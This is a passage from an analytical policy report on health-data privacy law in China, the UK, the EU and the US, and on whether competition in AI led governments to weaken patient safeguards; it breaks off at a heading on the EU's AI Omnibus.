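Suppose a Chinese company ran the same lung cancer project using 200,000 scans from three public hospitals in Shanghai. The main law is the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which took effect in November 2021. Article 13 lists seven grounds for using personal information, including consent, contracts, legal duties and public health emergencies, but not research or legitimate interest (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, English translation by Creemers and Webster, 2021). The company therefore lacks the two GDPR provisions a European developer would normally rely on and will usually need the patients' consent.

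The PIPL classes medical information as sensitive, and Article 29 requires "separate consent" for it, so a general form signed at admission is unlikely to be enough. Hospitals need separate consent again before they give a record to another organisation that will decide how to use it, and they must ask the patient again if the purpose changes. Patients can withdraw consent later, and hospitals generally may not turn them away for refusing it.

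The company could avoid all this by using anonymised scans, which the PIPL doesn't cover, but information counts as anonymised only if nobody can trace it to a person or restore the original. Scans with codes in place of names are only "de-identified", so they remain personal information. The hospitals would also need ethical approval. China's 2023 rules on medical research allow the use of personal information only with participants' knowledge and permission, according to *《涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法》对健康信息数据相关研究的新要求及审查要点*, an article by Chen, He and colleagues (2024) on what ethics committees should check.

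Public bodies can use personal information without consent when their legal duties require it, and Article 35 lets them do so without telling people if notifying them would impede those duties. A health authority that pools hospital records to track an epidemic could rely on these provisions. The company couldn't, though it would benefit if the authority later let developers work on the pooled records.

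The Data Security Law, also from 2021, classifies data as general, important or core according to its importance to the state. The Atlantic Council's researchers note that health records are more likely to count as important when a data set is very large, combines data from several hospitals or is used to train AI. The 200,000 scans could be classified as important without the patients having any say, and whoever holds them would then have to assess the risks and report to the authorities.

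If the company builds a medical chatbot instead, it must also follow the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Developers must use lawfully obtained training data, and must have consent or another legal ground for any personal information in it. The Chinese law firm Han Kun Law Offices, in its newsletter *汉坤专递* (2023), judged the final measures much more tolerant of the technology than the April draft. For example, the draft would have made developers guarantee the accuracy and diversity of training data, while the final text requires them to take effective steps to improve both. The rule on consent stayed almost the same. In this case, regulators dropped a planned requirement for developers without removing any existing protection for patients.

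### Which controls can a patient lift?

Whether a patient's consent alone can lift a control helps show whom the control protects. A woman who agrees to let a company train on her scan removes the main obstacle under the PIPL, but if she agrees to let a research team send her genome to a laboratory in Boston, the team still has to meet government requirements.

China has had separate rules for genetic data since 1998, and the State Council, its cabinet, rewrote them in 2019. Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic samples or send them abroad. They may use the samples for research only with a Chinese partner, which must receive a copy of all the data. Before a Chinese institution gives genetic information to a foreign recipient, it must report to the National Health Commission, the health ministry, and submit a backup. Fines for foreign violators can reach 10 million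 yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Biosecurity Law, according to *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, an article by Nye and Sun for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank critical of Beijing.

| Control | Can the patient's agreement lift it? | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Separate consent for health data | Yes | Patients |
| Written consent for genetic research | Yes | Patients |
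| Ethical review | No | Patients |
| Approval of large genetic collections | No | The state, and patients in part |
| Security assessment of large exports | No | The state, and patients in part |
| Backup copy before genetic data goes abroad | No | The state |
| Ban on foreign organisations collecting samples | No | The state |

Ethical review is an exception to the test, since it protects patients who might agree too readily. The genetic rules also let participants withdraw from research at any time and without conditions, as Su, Zhang and Wang (2024) explain in *论人类遗传资源提供者同意撤回权的行使*. European patients would recognise this right.

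The Ministry of Science and Technology's *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则* (2023), the detailed rules for applying the 2019 regulation on human genetic resources, exclude clinical records, images such as scans, and protein and metabolic data. AI developers who work with scans are therefore much freer than those who work with genomes.

The genetic rules also don't cover the police, because the regulation leaves the collection of samples for criminal investigations to other laws. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that authorities in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65, partly through a free health check programme. Controls on foreign access to genetic data don't protect people from collection by their own government.

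### Records as a factor of production

The General Office of the State Council (2016) described health data as a basic national strategic resource and a source of economic growth. It told officials to open up the data and end "information silos", the separate systems that stop hospitals from sharing records. In 2020 the government named data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. China, like Europe, was therefore using the language of national advantage well before ChatGPT. This language also came before the PIPL, which gave patients stronger rights on paper.

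The National Data Administration, a government body that promotes the use of data, published the "Data Elements ×" plan with 16 other bodies in January 2024. The multiplication sign stands for the idea that data multiplies the output of other industries. Health care is one of the plan's twelve fields. Public hospitals may share data, within the law, with businesses such as insurers and care homes to help them design better products.

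The government wants much of this sharing to happen through authorised operation, in which a public body licenses a company to turn public data into products and sell them. Since December 2022, national policy has been that raw data should stay where it is and be "usable but not visible". For example, an insurer that wanted to price a policy for people with diabetes would ask the licensed operator, which would analyse hospital records inside a closed system and sell the insurer a table of risks by age and sex. The insurer would never see a patient's file.

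This limits leaks, but the authorisation comes from the government, not the patients. Under the PIPL, the operator would still need consent or another legal ground to analyse identifiable records inside a closed system, even if the result is a table of averages that is probably anonymous.

The most detailed plan for medicine is the National Health Commission's *关于促进和规范“人工智能+医疗卫生”应用发展的实施意见* (2025), the "AI plus healthcare" opinions issued with four other bodies in October. Its goals for 2027 are high-quality health data sets, secure "trusted data spaces" for sharing them, and AI models for particular diseases. Selected hospitals will pool medical images to help develop large models. A national network will connect every public and private medical institution and use each person's identity card number to link their records. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health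 sector* (2025) reports a goal of giving nearly all community and village clinics AI to help with diagnosis by 2030.

Linking records by identity number would solve a problem that slows research in many countries. It would also make a leak more harmful, because Chinese people use the same number for banking and travel.

The opinions also promise a system for the authorised operation of clinical data, so the national terms of access were still unsettled in October 2025. They promise a "negative list" for data security and personal information too. In Chinese policy, a negative list usually names what the government forbids or restricts and leaves the rest open. Such a list can shift the burden of proof, because a use that nobody thought to list would need no special justification. An administrative list can't override the PIPL, but a hospital manager may well consult only the list.

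### Shanghai's approach

Local governments turn these plans into projects. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *上海市发展医学人工智能工作方案(2025—2027年)* (2024), a plan for medical AI, aims to make the city a global centre for the technology. It relies on federated learning and other methods that let developers learn from records without collecting them. These include homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decoding it, and differential privacy, which adds small random errors so that a result reveals very little about any one person.

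In the lung cancer example, each hospital would train the model on its own scans and send back only the adjustments to the model, with random errors added, so the company would never receive a scan. This is at least as secure as the environments the NHS uses for research. But training still uses each patient's scan, so these methods don't settle whether the hospital must ask for the patient's consent.

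The plan lists the city's economy and informatisation commission first among the bodies responsible for this data work, ahead of any health authority. Beijing describes its ambitions in more openly competitive terms. In its draft plan for AI in medicine, *北京市加快推动“人工智能+医药健康”创新发展行动计划（2025-2027年）*, the Beijing Municipal Government counts the city's concentration of health data among its strengths and urges officials to seize a strategic opportunity. Xinjiang plans a single pooled database for medical AI by 2028, according to the Xinjiang Health Commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*. Officials in Xinjiang have collected DNA on a mass scale, so a pooled health database there raises concerns that it wouldn't raise in Shanghai.

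### Easier exports since 2024

In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, relaxed its rules on sending personal information abroad. An organisation must now undergo a security assessment by the regulator if it sends health data on 10,000 or more people abroad in a calendar year. Below that number, it can sign a standard contract with the recipient or get a certificate.

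The old rules had the same threshold but counted everyone whose records had been sent abroad since the start of the previous year. A hospital that sent records of 6,000 patients abroad in each of two years would have reached 12,000 and needed an assessment. Now it stays under the limit in both years. The old rules also required an assessment for any export by an organisation that handled information on more than a million people, so a large hospital needed one even to send a single record. That requirement now applies only to operators of critical infrastructure.

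The regulator also no longer requires exporters to treat their data as important data unless the authorities have told them it is or published a notice saying so. Free trade zones may draw up their own lists of data that still need checks.

These changes mostly loosened controls that protect the state. Exporters must still tell patients who will receive their information and obtain their separate consent. Patients do lose some protection, because the assessment also considered risks to them, and a contract between two companies is a weaker check. The changes made little difference to genomes, which remain subject to the genetic rules.

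China does allow some health data to leave the country. In January 2023 the regulator approved the first transfer under the new export system, for cancer research by Beijing Friendship Hospital with a university medical centre in Amsterdam. But the Atlantic Council's report cites a 2025 Reuters story about major European research funders pausing their work because of China's data rules.

### The 2026 draft on genetic data

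On 8 May 2026 the National Health Commission published a draft revision of the rules on human genetic resources (HGR), the official term for samples and the genetic information in them. It asked for comments by 7 June. In *China’s HGR Draft Rules Signal Regulatory Easing*, the lawyers Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) expect the revision to make research and investment easier.

Under the draft, researchers would need state approval for a large population study only if it collected samples from more than 10,000 people. The threshold was 500 in 2019 and has been 3,000 since 2023. Chinese researchers who want samples from 8,000 people, for example, would no longer have to apply. The National Health Commission's draft, *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则（征求意见稿）*, requires applicants to send the commission their consent form and proof of ethical review. Dropping the application for such studies would remove an outside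 check on whether participants had been properly asked for consent. Researchers would still need written consent and review by an ethics committee, so patients would lose some protection, but not much.

The draft would also narrow the definition of a foreign organisation. At present, a company counts as foreign if foreigners hold at least half of it or have significant influence through vetoes or contracts. The draft keeps only the 50% test. A Chinese gene-sequencing company in which an American fund owns 40% and can veto major decisions could then collect samples itself. Gu and colleagues point out that companies controlled by foreign investors through contracts instead of shares, a common arrangement in Chinese technology, might also no longer count as foreign. They warn that officials may still look at such arrangements case by case.

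Nye and Sun see the same draft as tightening control. They object most to Article 39, which would require scientists to deposit genetic data with the China National Center for Bioinformation, a state gene bank, before publishing it abroad or presenting it at a conference. Gu and colleagues welcome the article because the deposit would replace a report that can take one or two weeks.

The two accounts are compatible. Scientists already had to give the state a backup copy, so Article 39 would mainly speed up the process and put the copies in one place. Nye and Sun are right that another exemption would shrink, because a Chinese institution in an approved joint project could share data with its foreign partner without a separate report only if the permit or filing named that partner. The draft would therefore require less of researchers, while the state would still get a copy of the data that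 leaves China.

### Guidelines without penalties

Later in May, the Ministry of Science and Technology released *人体基因数据研究伦理指引*, ethical guidelines for research on human genetic data. They forbid genetic discrimination in areas such as jobs, schooling and insurance. They also extend privacy protection to families and ethnic groups, since one person's genome reveals much about their relatives. Under the guidelines, researchers should not use minorities' data in ways that could lead to those groups' exclusion.

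The trade press treated the new ethics guidelines as a crackdown, as in *China tightens oversight of human genetic data with new ethics guidelines* (MLex, 2026). Official coverage was similar. *Ethical Guidelines to Regulate Human Genetic Data Research* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2026) quotes the academician Cong Bin, who described a move from "principled advocacy" to "refined guidance". *China Strengthens Oversight of Human Genetic Data Through New Ethical Guidelines* (Cisema, 2026) gives a better account of the guidelines' legal force, concluding that they create no new legal duties. They contain no penalties, though ethics committees may well start to apply them.

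One passage in the guidelines could make research easier by allowing broad consent, in which a participant agrees to future research in general terms, and dynamic consent, in which researchers keep in touch and ask again as projects change. Both are allowed only within existing law, and the PIPL requires new consent when the purpose changes. Dynamic consent fits that rule much better, because broad consent is meant to avoid asking again.

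### What happens in practice

The best-documented enforcement concerns the genetic rules. In 2018 the science ministry published penalties it had imposed since 2015. It had punished Huashan Hospital in Shanghai and a company in BGI, a large Chinese gene-sequencing group, for working with Oxford University and sending some genetic information abroad online. It had also punished a subsidiary of the drug services company WuXi AppTec for exporting more than 5,000 samples of human serum as dog plasma. The offence in both cases was acting without a state permit. Nye and Sun note that Chinese regulators rarely publish such cases and probably did so to deter others.

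The PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual revenue. In a lawsuit, the organisation must prove that it was not at fault, which helps patients. State bodies that break the law face milder consequences. Article 68 leaves it to their superiors or the regulators to order a correction and discipline the staff responsible.

Leaks do come to light, often because the information spreads in public. In April 2020 a list with the addresses and identity numbers of more than 6,000 people who had passed through a hospital in Jiaozhou, eastern China, circulated on the messaging app WeChat. Police detained three people. A few years earlier, a Shanghai court convicted a worker at the city's disease control centre who had stolen the records of about 300,000 newborns to sell. Both cases predate the PIPL, so they show why China needed the law but not whether it has worked.

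Chinese scholars openly criticise the handling of genetic data, including how companies obtain consent. In *中国个人基因组数据共享的规制失效及其完善路径*, a study of consumer gene testing, Wang and Liu argue that testing companies get customers' consent easily, anonymise the data ineffectively and earn money by sharing the data. In *基因信息应用中的伦理风险与治理路径*, on the ethics of genetic data, Wu and Sun (2025) find that storage is fragmented and risk control weak. Both papers are legal and ethical analyses rather than audits, and hospitals may behave better than companies that sell tests by post.

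Outsiders can check very little of this. The regulator that enforces the PIPL is also an office of the Communist Party, and no independent authority reviews its decisions. A 2024 change to the State Secrets Law lets officials restrict "work secrets", information that is not formally secret but could have adverse effects if released. Gu and colleagues can't tell whether the health commission will publish its penalties under the new genetic rules. The mistake about who could see NHS patients' names became public only through a newspaper. A similar mistake in a Chinese data platform could easily stay hidden, so a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that patients are safe.

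### Does lax privacy give China an advantage?

Western advocates of looser rules often argue that China's weak privacy protection gives its developers more data. The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularized a general version of this argument in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which compared China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil. For health AI, the argument holds only if Chinese rules are lax, this laxity gives developers more usable records, and those records lead to better products.

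China's written rules are fairly strict for companies. A private developer who wants identifiable hospital scans has fewer legal grounds for getting them in China than in the EU, and far fewer than a US developer who buys de-identified records. The argument that China is lax is stronger when it concerns practice, since a rule hardly constrains gene-testing companies when they satisfy it with a quick tick-box. But nobody has measured how often Chinese hospitals give developers records without proper consent.

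Chinese developers also complain of too little data. *医学人工智能公共服务平台研究与建设* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese military's main hospital in Beijing, lists shortages of data and computing power among the obstacles to medical AI. The researchers were presenting a platform meant to solve these problems, so they had a reason to stress them. Government plans support their claim, though. In 2016 the State Council wanted to end information silos, and in 2025 the health commission was still planning to connect every hospital. China's population of 1.4 billion doesn't help a developer who needs to match each scan with a later diagnosis if the two records are in different hospitals' systems. Sudlow found a similar problem in the NHS.

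Any Chinese advantage is more likely to come from the state's power to pool records than from companies' freedom to take them. If the national network works as planned, officials could assemble linked data on a scale that no European country can match, without asking each patient for permission. State collections can grow quickly. The main genomic archive at the China National Center for Bioinformation, which isn't limited to human data, grew from 15 petabytes (15 million gigabytes) in mid-2022 to more than 100 in February 2026.

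Nye and Sun see a different advantage for China. Its scientists can use open American, European and Japanese gene banks, while foreigners can't get Chinese genetic data on similar terms. This advantage comes from strict Chinese export controls and Western openness, not from lax privacy, so weakening patients' consent in Europe or America wouldn't remove it.

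## How did safeguards weaken, and was competition the cause?

Western governments have been changing their privacy rules, even though looser rules would not give Western developers the pooled records that China's government hopes to assemble. The table lists the main changes since 2021 in all four jurisdictions, including two American measures meant to strengthen protection, the HIPAA Security Rule and the limits on bulk data. Its columns follow the five-point test.

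| Change | Rule before | Proposed | Adopted | In practice | Competition cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England: GP data collection, 2021 | Practices decided what to share | Central collection of coded records | No, suspended | Opt-outs rose sharply | No |
| England: contractor access to the NHS platform | Assessment allowed NHS England staff only | No public proposal | Access confirmed in June 2026 | 36 supplier engineers had some access | No |
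| UK: earlier data bill | Broad definition of personal data | Narrower definition | No, lapsed in 2024 | No change | Yes |
| UK: research rules in the 2025 Act | Individual notice of new research uses | Public notice if individual notice is disproportionate | Yes | Too early to tell | Yes |
| Germany: health data use act, 2024 | Some states required consent | Reuse without consent | Yes | Research centre opened in October 2025 | Yes |
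| EU: European Health Data Space, 2025 | Consent rules varied by country | Permits for secondary use, no opt-out | In part, with an opt-out | Mostly starts in 2029 | Yes |
| EU: Data Omnibus | General GDPR rules covered AI | Narrower definition of personal data, easier AI training | Pending | No change yet | Yes |
| US: HTI-5 | 60 criteria for record software | Remove 34 | In part, 14 removed | Starts on 28 December 2026 | Yes |
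| US: HIPAA Privacy Rule | 30 days to supply records | Faster copies, more sharing with social services | Yes | Hospitals must comply by July 2027 | No |
| US: HIPAA Security Rule | Encryption not always required | Stricter security | Delayed | No change | No |
| US: bulk data transfers | Few limits on sales abroad | Ban bulk sales to six countries | Yes | In force since April 2025 | Yes, rivalry with China |
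| China: data exports, 2024 | Security assessment for many exports | Fewer assessments | Yes | Effect on patients unknown | Unclear |
| China: genetic data draft, 2026 | State approval for studies of over 3,000 people | Raise the threshold to 10,000 | Pending | No change yet | Unclear |

Eight of these were proposals in Britain, the EU or the US that would have loosened at least one safeguard. Three passed with their main elements intact: Germany's act, Britain's research rules and the HIPAA Privacy Rule changes. The European Health Data Space and HTI-5 passed in part. The GP data collection and Britain's earlier data bill failed, and the Data Omnibus is pending.

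If Parliament accepted the Council's version, the Data Omnibus would also count as partly adopted. The Council kept two of the six provisions that matter most for AI and health data, narrowed one and seems to have left out the other three.

Governments mostly dropped the proposals whose harms were easiest to explain to patients, such as a European system with no right to refuse, or record software without log-in controls. This fits the two-country example, in which competition removes moderately valuable protections but keeps the most valuable ones. Domestic politics could explain the pattern equally well, because obvious harms attract opponents.

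### Six ways to lose protection

Narrowing the scope of a law has the widest effect, because it ends every duty at once. The Commission's version of the Data Omnibus would have done this for any AI company holding coded scans it couldn't trace to patients. Patients could not have objected to the company's use of their scans or complained to the regulator about it.

A wider exemption from one duty can also weaken protections that depend on it, even if they remain in law. Britain's 2025 Act loosened the notice rule and left patients' right to object intact, but this made the right harder to use because patients may never hear about a project.

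Germany changed a default when it began sending electronic patient records to its research centre unless the patient objects. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 30 would agree if asked, 5 would refuse and 65 would never reply. Researchers would get 30 records if patients had to opt in and 95 if they had to opt out. The change in default would add 65 records without any patient changing their mind, and nobody would know what those 65 patients think.

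Suppliers can gain wider access to health data without a vote. The example is the contractors on the NHS platform, though it is still unclear whether their access was new.

In the US, HHS delayed the stronger HIPAA Security Rule. The existing rule, written in 2003, protects patients less as attackers improve.

The remaining way safeguards weakened is through less disclosure. HTI-5 removes the source attributes for predictive tools, so hospital staff who might notice other problems have less information.

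### Weaker enforcement in Britain

Data protection can also weaken when regulators enforce the law less, and the most detailed figures on this come from the UK. The Information Commissioner's Office issued 31 reprimands (public criticisms without a penalty) in the year to March 2024, 9 the next year and 7 the year after that. In the year to March 2025 it issued only two fines under the UK GDPR, while Germany and Spain each issued more than 200. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, called this "a severe and serious weakening of information rights regulation".

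Fines then recovered. For the year to March 2026, the ICO's *Objective 1* (2026) lists seven data protection fines, which add up to £32.3 million, and two enforcement notices, which order an organisation to fix a problem. With £1.4 million for nuisance marketing, the total was £33.8 million, of which £18.3 million is under appeal, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026). Reddit and the outsourcing firm Capita account for more than £28 million. Since 2023, penalties have become fewer and larger. The average fine rose from £675,000 to £3.2 million in three years, according to Compare the Cloud's *Fewer fines, much bigger bills* (2026).

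One of the seven fines involved genetic data. The testing company 23andMe had to pay £2.31 million because it had no extra check before a user downloaded raw genetic data. A hacker had got in with passwords stolen from other websites. None of the seven fines was against an NHS body.

Workload may explain some of the fall in reprimands. The share of complaints that the ICO handled within six months fell from 98% to 69% in a year, Local Government Lawyer (2026) reports. A shortage of money doesn't explain the fall in reprimands. The ICO's income from the fees that organisations pay it rose by a third over the same year, from £73.8 million to £98 million, according to its *March 2026 management accounts* (2026).

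For hospitals, the ICO's policy on public bodies matters more. John Edwards, the information commissioner until he resigned in June 2026, preferred to reprimand public bodies rather than fine them. He argued that fines "risk punishing the same people harmed by a breach", because they take money from public services, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog to continue with its public sector approach*. He had made much the same argument earlier in ITPro's *ICO*. Open Rights Group replies in *ICO's failure to enforce is putting the public at risk* that some authorities failed for years to give people their own records and still received only reprimands. Edwards has a point about hospital budgets, but reprimands don't protect anyone if they change nothing. The policy also continued an older practice, since the ICO did not fine the Royal Free over DeepMind in 2017.

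Some critics blame competition. An open letter discussed in *PR and penalties*, by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, attributes weak enforcement partly to how the ICO interprets its duty to promote growth. If that were the main reason, companies should have been treated most leniently, but they paid more than 99% of the £32.3 million in fines. Slaughter and May's *Cyber enforcement* (2026) also found that the ICO took less action in 2025 but aimed much more of it at the private sector. *PR and penalties* adds that a disproportionate number of the fines on companies are reduced after the ICO announces them, so the growth duty may still have some influence.

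The 2025 Act that loosened the notice rules also strengthened the ICO's powers. The ICO can require people to attend interviews and make an organisation pay for a report on its own conduct, according to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet*.

The rest of Europe shows no sign of a general retreat. In October 2026, Norway, which applies the GDPR, imposed its largest data protection fine ever on the Microsoft subsidiary Xandr for spreading sensitive data about users of the gay dating app Grindr. *Digitaler Omnibus*, collected coverage from the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports the fine. It also describes Moritz Hennemann, whom the German parliament elected as federal data protection commissioner in June, as an advocate of business-oriented data protection. He has been in the job too briefly to show whether that affects enforcement.

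### The missing impact assessment

The European Commission normally publishes an impact assessment before a major proposal, studying its likely effects and the alternatives. It did not make a full one for the Digital Omnibus. These assessments are different from those a hospital makes before it uses data in a new way.

The European Commission instead published a long analysis, its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), dated the same day as the proposal. In it, the Commission described the amendments as "technical in their nature" and promised the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. The annexes include checks on competitiveness and small businesses but not on fundamental rights. The chapters on data sharing, cookies, incident reporting and the AI Act each have a section on preserving the objectives of the rules, but the chapter on the GDPR does not.

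Consultation was also limited. According to EDRi (2025), the Commission's call for evidence did not mention any plan to amend the GDPR. A patients' group that read the call had no reason to think it concerned medical records. Industry associations replied with requests about the GDPR anyway, because they employ people to follow such calls.

The EU's data protection authorities regretted the lack of a full assessment and thought the Commission had paid too little attention to harmful effects on people's rights, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, criticises the Commission for presenting substantive changes as technical ones. That criticism seems fair for the proposed change to the definition of personal data, since that definition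 determines whether the GDPR applies.

The Commission had skipped impact assessments before. The *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission prepared three earlier packages, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission had called all three urgent without defining the word, and it gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability package. The ruling doesn't cover the Digital Omnibus, and the Commission did better there on one point. It has promised to publish such analyses within three months of a proposal, and it published the one for the Omnibus immediately.

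In April 2026 the Commission listed grounds that could justify urgency in future, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". A government that believes it is in an AI race can nearly always meet that test. This is the most direct way competitive language could weaken safeguards, because urgency removes the study that would have measured the harm.

Governments noticed the lack of impact assessments, but mainly where it might hurt businesses at home. In June their ambassadors discussed the missing assessment for a plan to let people refuse cookies once, in their browser, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The clause on legitimate interest for AI returned to the text that autumn without an assessment.

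The Data Omnibus started quickly but has since slowed. The AI Omnibus took effect eight months after the Commission proposed it, whereas the Council's working group met seven times on the Data Omnibus in the first half of 2026 alone, which gave opponents time to remove provisions.

### What held

Independent authorities had the most visible success. The Council dropped the new definition of personal data soon after the EDPB and EDPS (2026) objected to it, though some governments also wanted it removed. The authorities had accepted the Commission's aim, which may have made their objection easier for governments to adopt. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, supported simplification "but not at the expense of fundamental rights". However, the quality of an authority's advice depends on the information it has, as the National Data Guardian found with the NHS platform.

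Courts can stop a government outright, as the EU's top court did when it struck down the Privacy Shield in 2020. They enforce whatever the law contains, so they can also remove protections, as the Texas judge did with the US rule on reproductive health records.

The EU's adequacy decision makes large changes to Britain's data protection rules expensive, but not small ones. It is the only safeguard that works through the economic interests that usually favour looser rules.

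The European Parliament and national governments added the opt-out to the European Health Data Space. The House of Lords tried but failed to narrow the British definition of research. In both cases, the argument was over a published text that campaigners could also quote.

In England, patients stopped the GP data collection by opting out in large numbers and backing the doctors who protested. This kind of pressure works quickly and doesn't need a lawyer, but it can't protect data the opt-out doesn't cover, such as the coded records in Foresight's training data.

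All of these defences depend on people learning of a change in time to oppose it. They worked mostly against bills and announcements. A newspaper revealed that contractors had access to NHS records, and a few scholars and campaigners who read annual reports brought the fall in British reprimands to light.

### Did the changes begin before the AI race?

Public talk of an AI race grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the idea that a country's health records are an economic asset is much older. David Cameron linked patient records to economic growth in 2011, and China's cabinet called health data a strategic resource in 2016. At least three of the eight Western proposals also predate ChatGPT: the GP data collection, the HIPAA Privacy Rule changes and the European Health Data Space.

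The AI race does explain some of the newer provisions, though these are a small part of the record. Without it, the Commission would have had no reason to write a clause confirming legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI, or an exception for sensitive data that remains in training sets. ONC would probably not have proposed that record-access rules cover autonomous AI systems.

Competition could also have revived older plans. HHS finished its 2021 HIPAA proposal while technology companies wanted patients to upload their records. The timing suggests a possible link, but HHS's stated reason was always better care.

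### Do governments that talk more about competition loosen more?

Officials cited competition or growth for six of the eight Western proposals. Two of the six passed, two passed in part, one failed and one is pending. Of the two that officials justified in other ways, one passed and one failed. With so few cases, one different result would change the pattern.

The evidence doesn't support a simple link between competition and weaker safeguards. HTI-5 has some of the strongest language about AI leadership, yet ONC dropped more than half of the cuts it proposed there. Rivalry with China led the United States to strictly limit sales of health data. China has described data as an economic resource for a decade, but its law still usually requires companies to get consent before using identifiable scans.

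EU governments responded differently to the same arguments from the Commission. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, Estonia, France, Austria and Slovenia firmly opposed reopening the GDPR, while Germany wanted to change it more systematically than the Commission's other supporters did. In October 2026 Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's mandate, while France and Slovenia did not. National interests in particular provisions, such as cookies and trade secrets, seem to have mattered more than general views on competitiveness.

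The clearest case of an economic argument defeating a privacy measure concerns cookies. The Commission had proposed letting users make their choice once in the browser and requiring websites to respect it for at least six months. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany and France warned this could harm the European economy, and that the Council rejected it. This matters for health because tracking can show that someone has been reading about HIV or miscarriage. But the proposal would have added protection, so its defeat is closer to Vogel and Kagan's "political drag" than to erosion.

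### Lobbying

Competition between countries and lobbying by companies are hard to separate, because companies often argue that their own interests are the country's. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, compares the Digital Omnibus with industry papers. Seven of eight changes the groups examined matched the positions of large technology companies and their associations, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

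Some of the matches are close. DIGITALEUROPE had asked the EU to clarify that coded data are not personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone, and to strengthen legitimate interest as a basis for developing AI. Dot Europe, another technology association, told the Danish government that the limits on sensitive data were a problem for AI, particularly in health care.

Other matches between what companies requested and what the Commission proposed are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse a person's request for their own data if answering would take disproportionate effort, while the Commission proposed letting them refuse if the person was abusing the right of access. For automated decisions, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves conclude that the insurance industry was decisive.

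A match between the Commission's position and the companies' shows that they agreed, but the Commission could have reached the same view by another route. Later events are better evidence of the lobby's influence. The Council removed much of what the industry had wanted, but the clause on legitimate interest came back, and the two groups call AI training a top priority of the technology lobby. Lobbying probably helped the clause return, but it did not control the whole process, since business associations spent the spring complaining about the Council's drafts.

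Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* objected that one of the members leading Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus had not declared her previous job at Meta as a potential conflict of interest. The draft report that the two committees published in June still largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also point to pressure from the Trump administration. If the EU loosened the GDPR to avoid a dispute with Washington, it would be responding to political pressure, and Europe might lose ground to American companies as a result.

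### Budgets, simplification and the courts

Tight health budgets explain several changes better than an AI race does. American hospitals resisted the stronger Security Rule because of its cost, the NHS wanted software to shorten waiting lists, and Edwards spared public bodies from fines to protect their services. None of these decisions depended on competition with a foreign rival. A hospital short of money, for example, has the same reasons to postpone encryption whether or not China is ahead in AI.

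Simplification is a weaker rival explanation, because the Commission justifies it as a way to improve competitiveness. But the simplification programme also covers laws that have little to do with AI, and the Ombudsman's cases show the same haste in other fields. The Digital Omnibus could therefore have begun without the AI race, though the race helps explain what went into it. The Commission's analysis records that businesses and other groups had repeatedly asked for clarity about how rules apply more than for changes to the rules. Guidance would have met much of that demand without amending the GDPR.

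Court rulings explain part of the change on coded records. The Commission said its new definition took account of the September 2025 ruling in EDPS v SRB, the Deloitte case, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The authorities replied that the definition didn't follow the case law. The ruling doesn't explain what the Commission added for companies that pass coded records to someone who can identify the patients. Competitiveness or lobbying might explain that addition, though the Council removed it.

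The evidence that competition weakened safeguards is therefore strongest in the EU, where officials cited it openly, shortened the preparation and wrote exceptions specifically for AI. Economic growth was also one motive for the British and German research laws, along with better medicine and less paperwork. Competition had little to do with the NHS contractors' access or the delayed American security rule.

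### Limits of the comparison

Thirteen changes are too few for statistical analysis and are not a random sample. Most became prominent because somebody objected, so the list probably contains too many proposals that failed or were scaled back. It also leaves out small changes that nobody reported, such as a new clause in a hospital's contract with a software supplier. The cases also affect one another, since Britain watches the EU's adequacy test and Europeans watch American companies.

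The enforcement figures are almost all British, so we can't tell from them how competition affects regulators in general. Stated reasons are also imperfect evidence, because an official who wants a looser rule may talk about growth to persuade a finance ministry, or about patients to persuade other people.

Finally, six of the thirteen changes either have no final text or do not yet apply. Most of the evidence is therefore about what governments wrote rather than what happened to patients' records.

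## What does the record suggest for AI safety rules?

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's data laws and its AI Act, giving competitiveness as a reason for both. It did not carry out a full impact assessment for either proposal. The AI Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, while the Data Omnibus is still under negotiation. Because the two proposals began in such similar circumstances, comparing them is the best available test of whether AI rules are easier to loosen than data rules.

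### What the AI Omnibus changed

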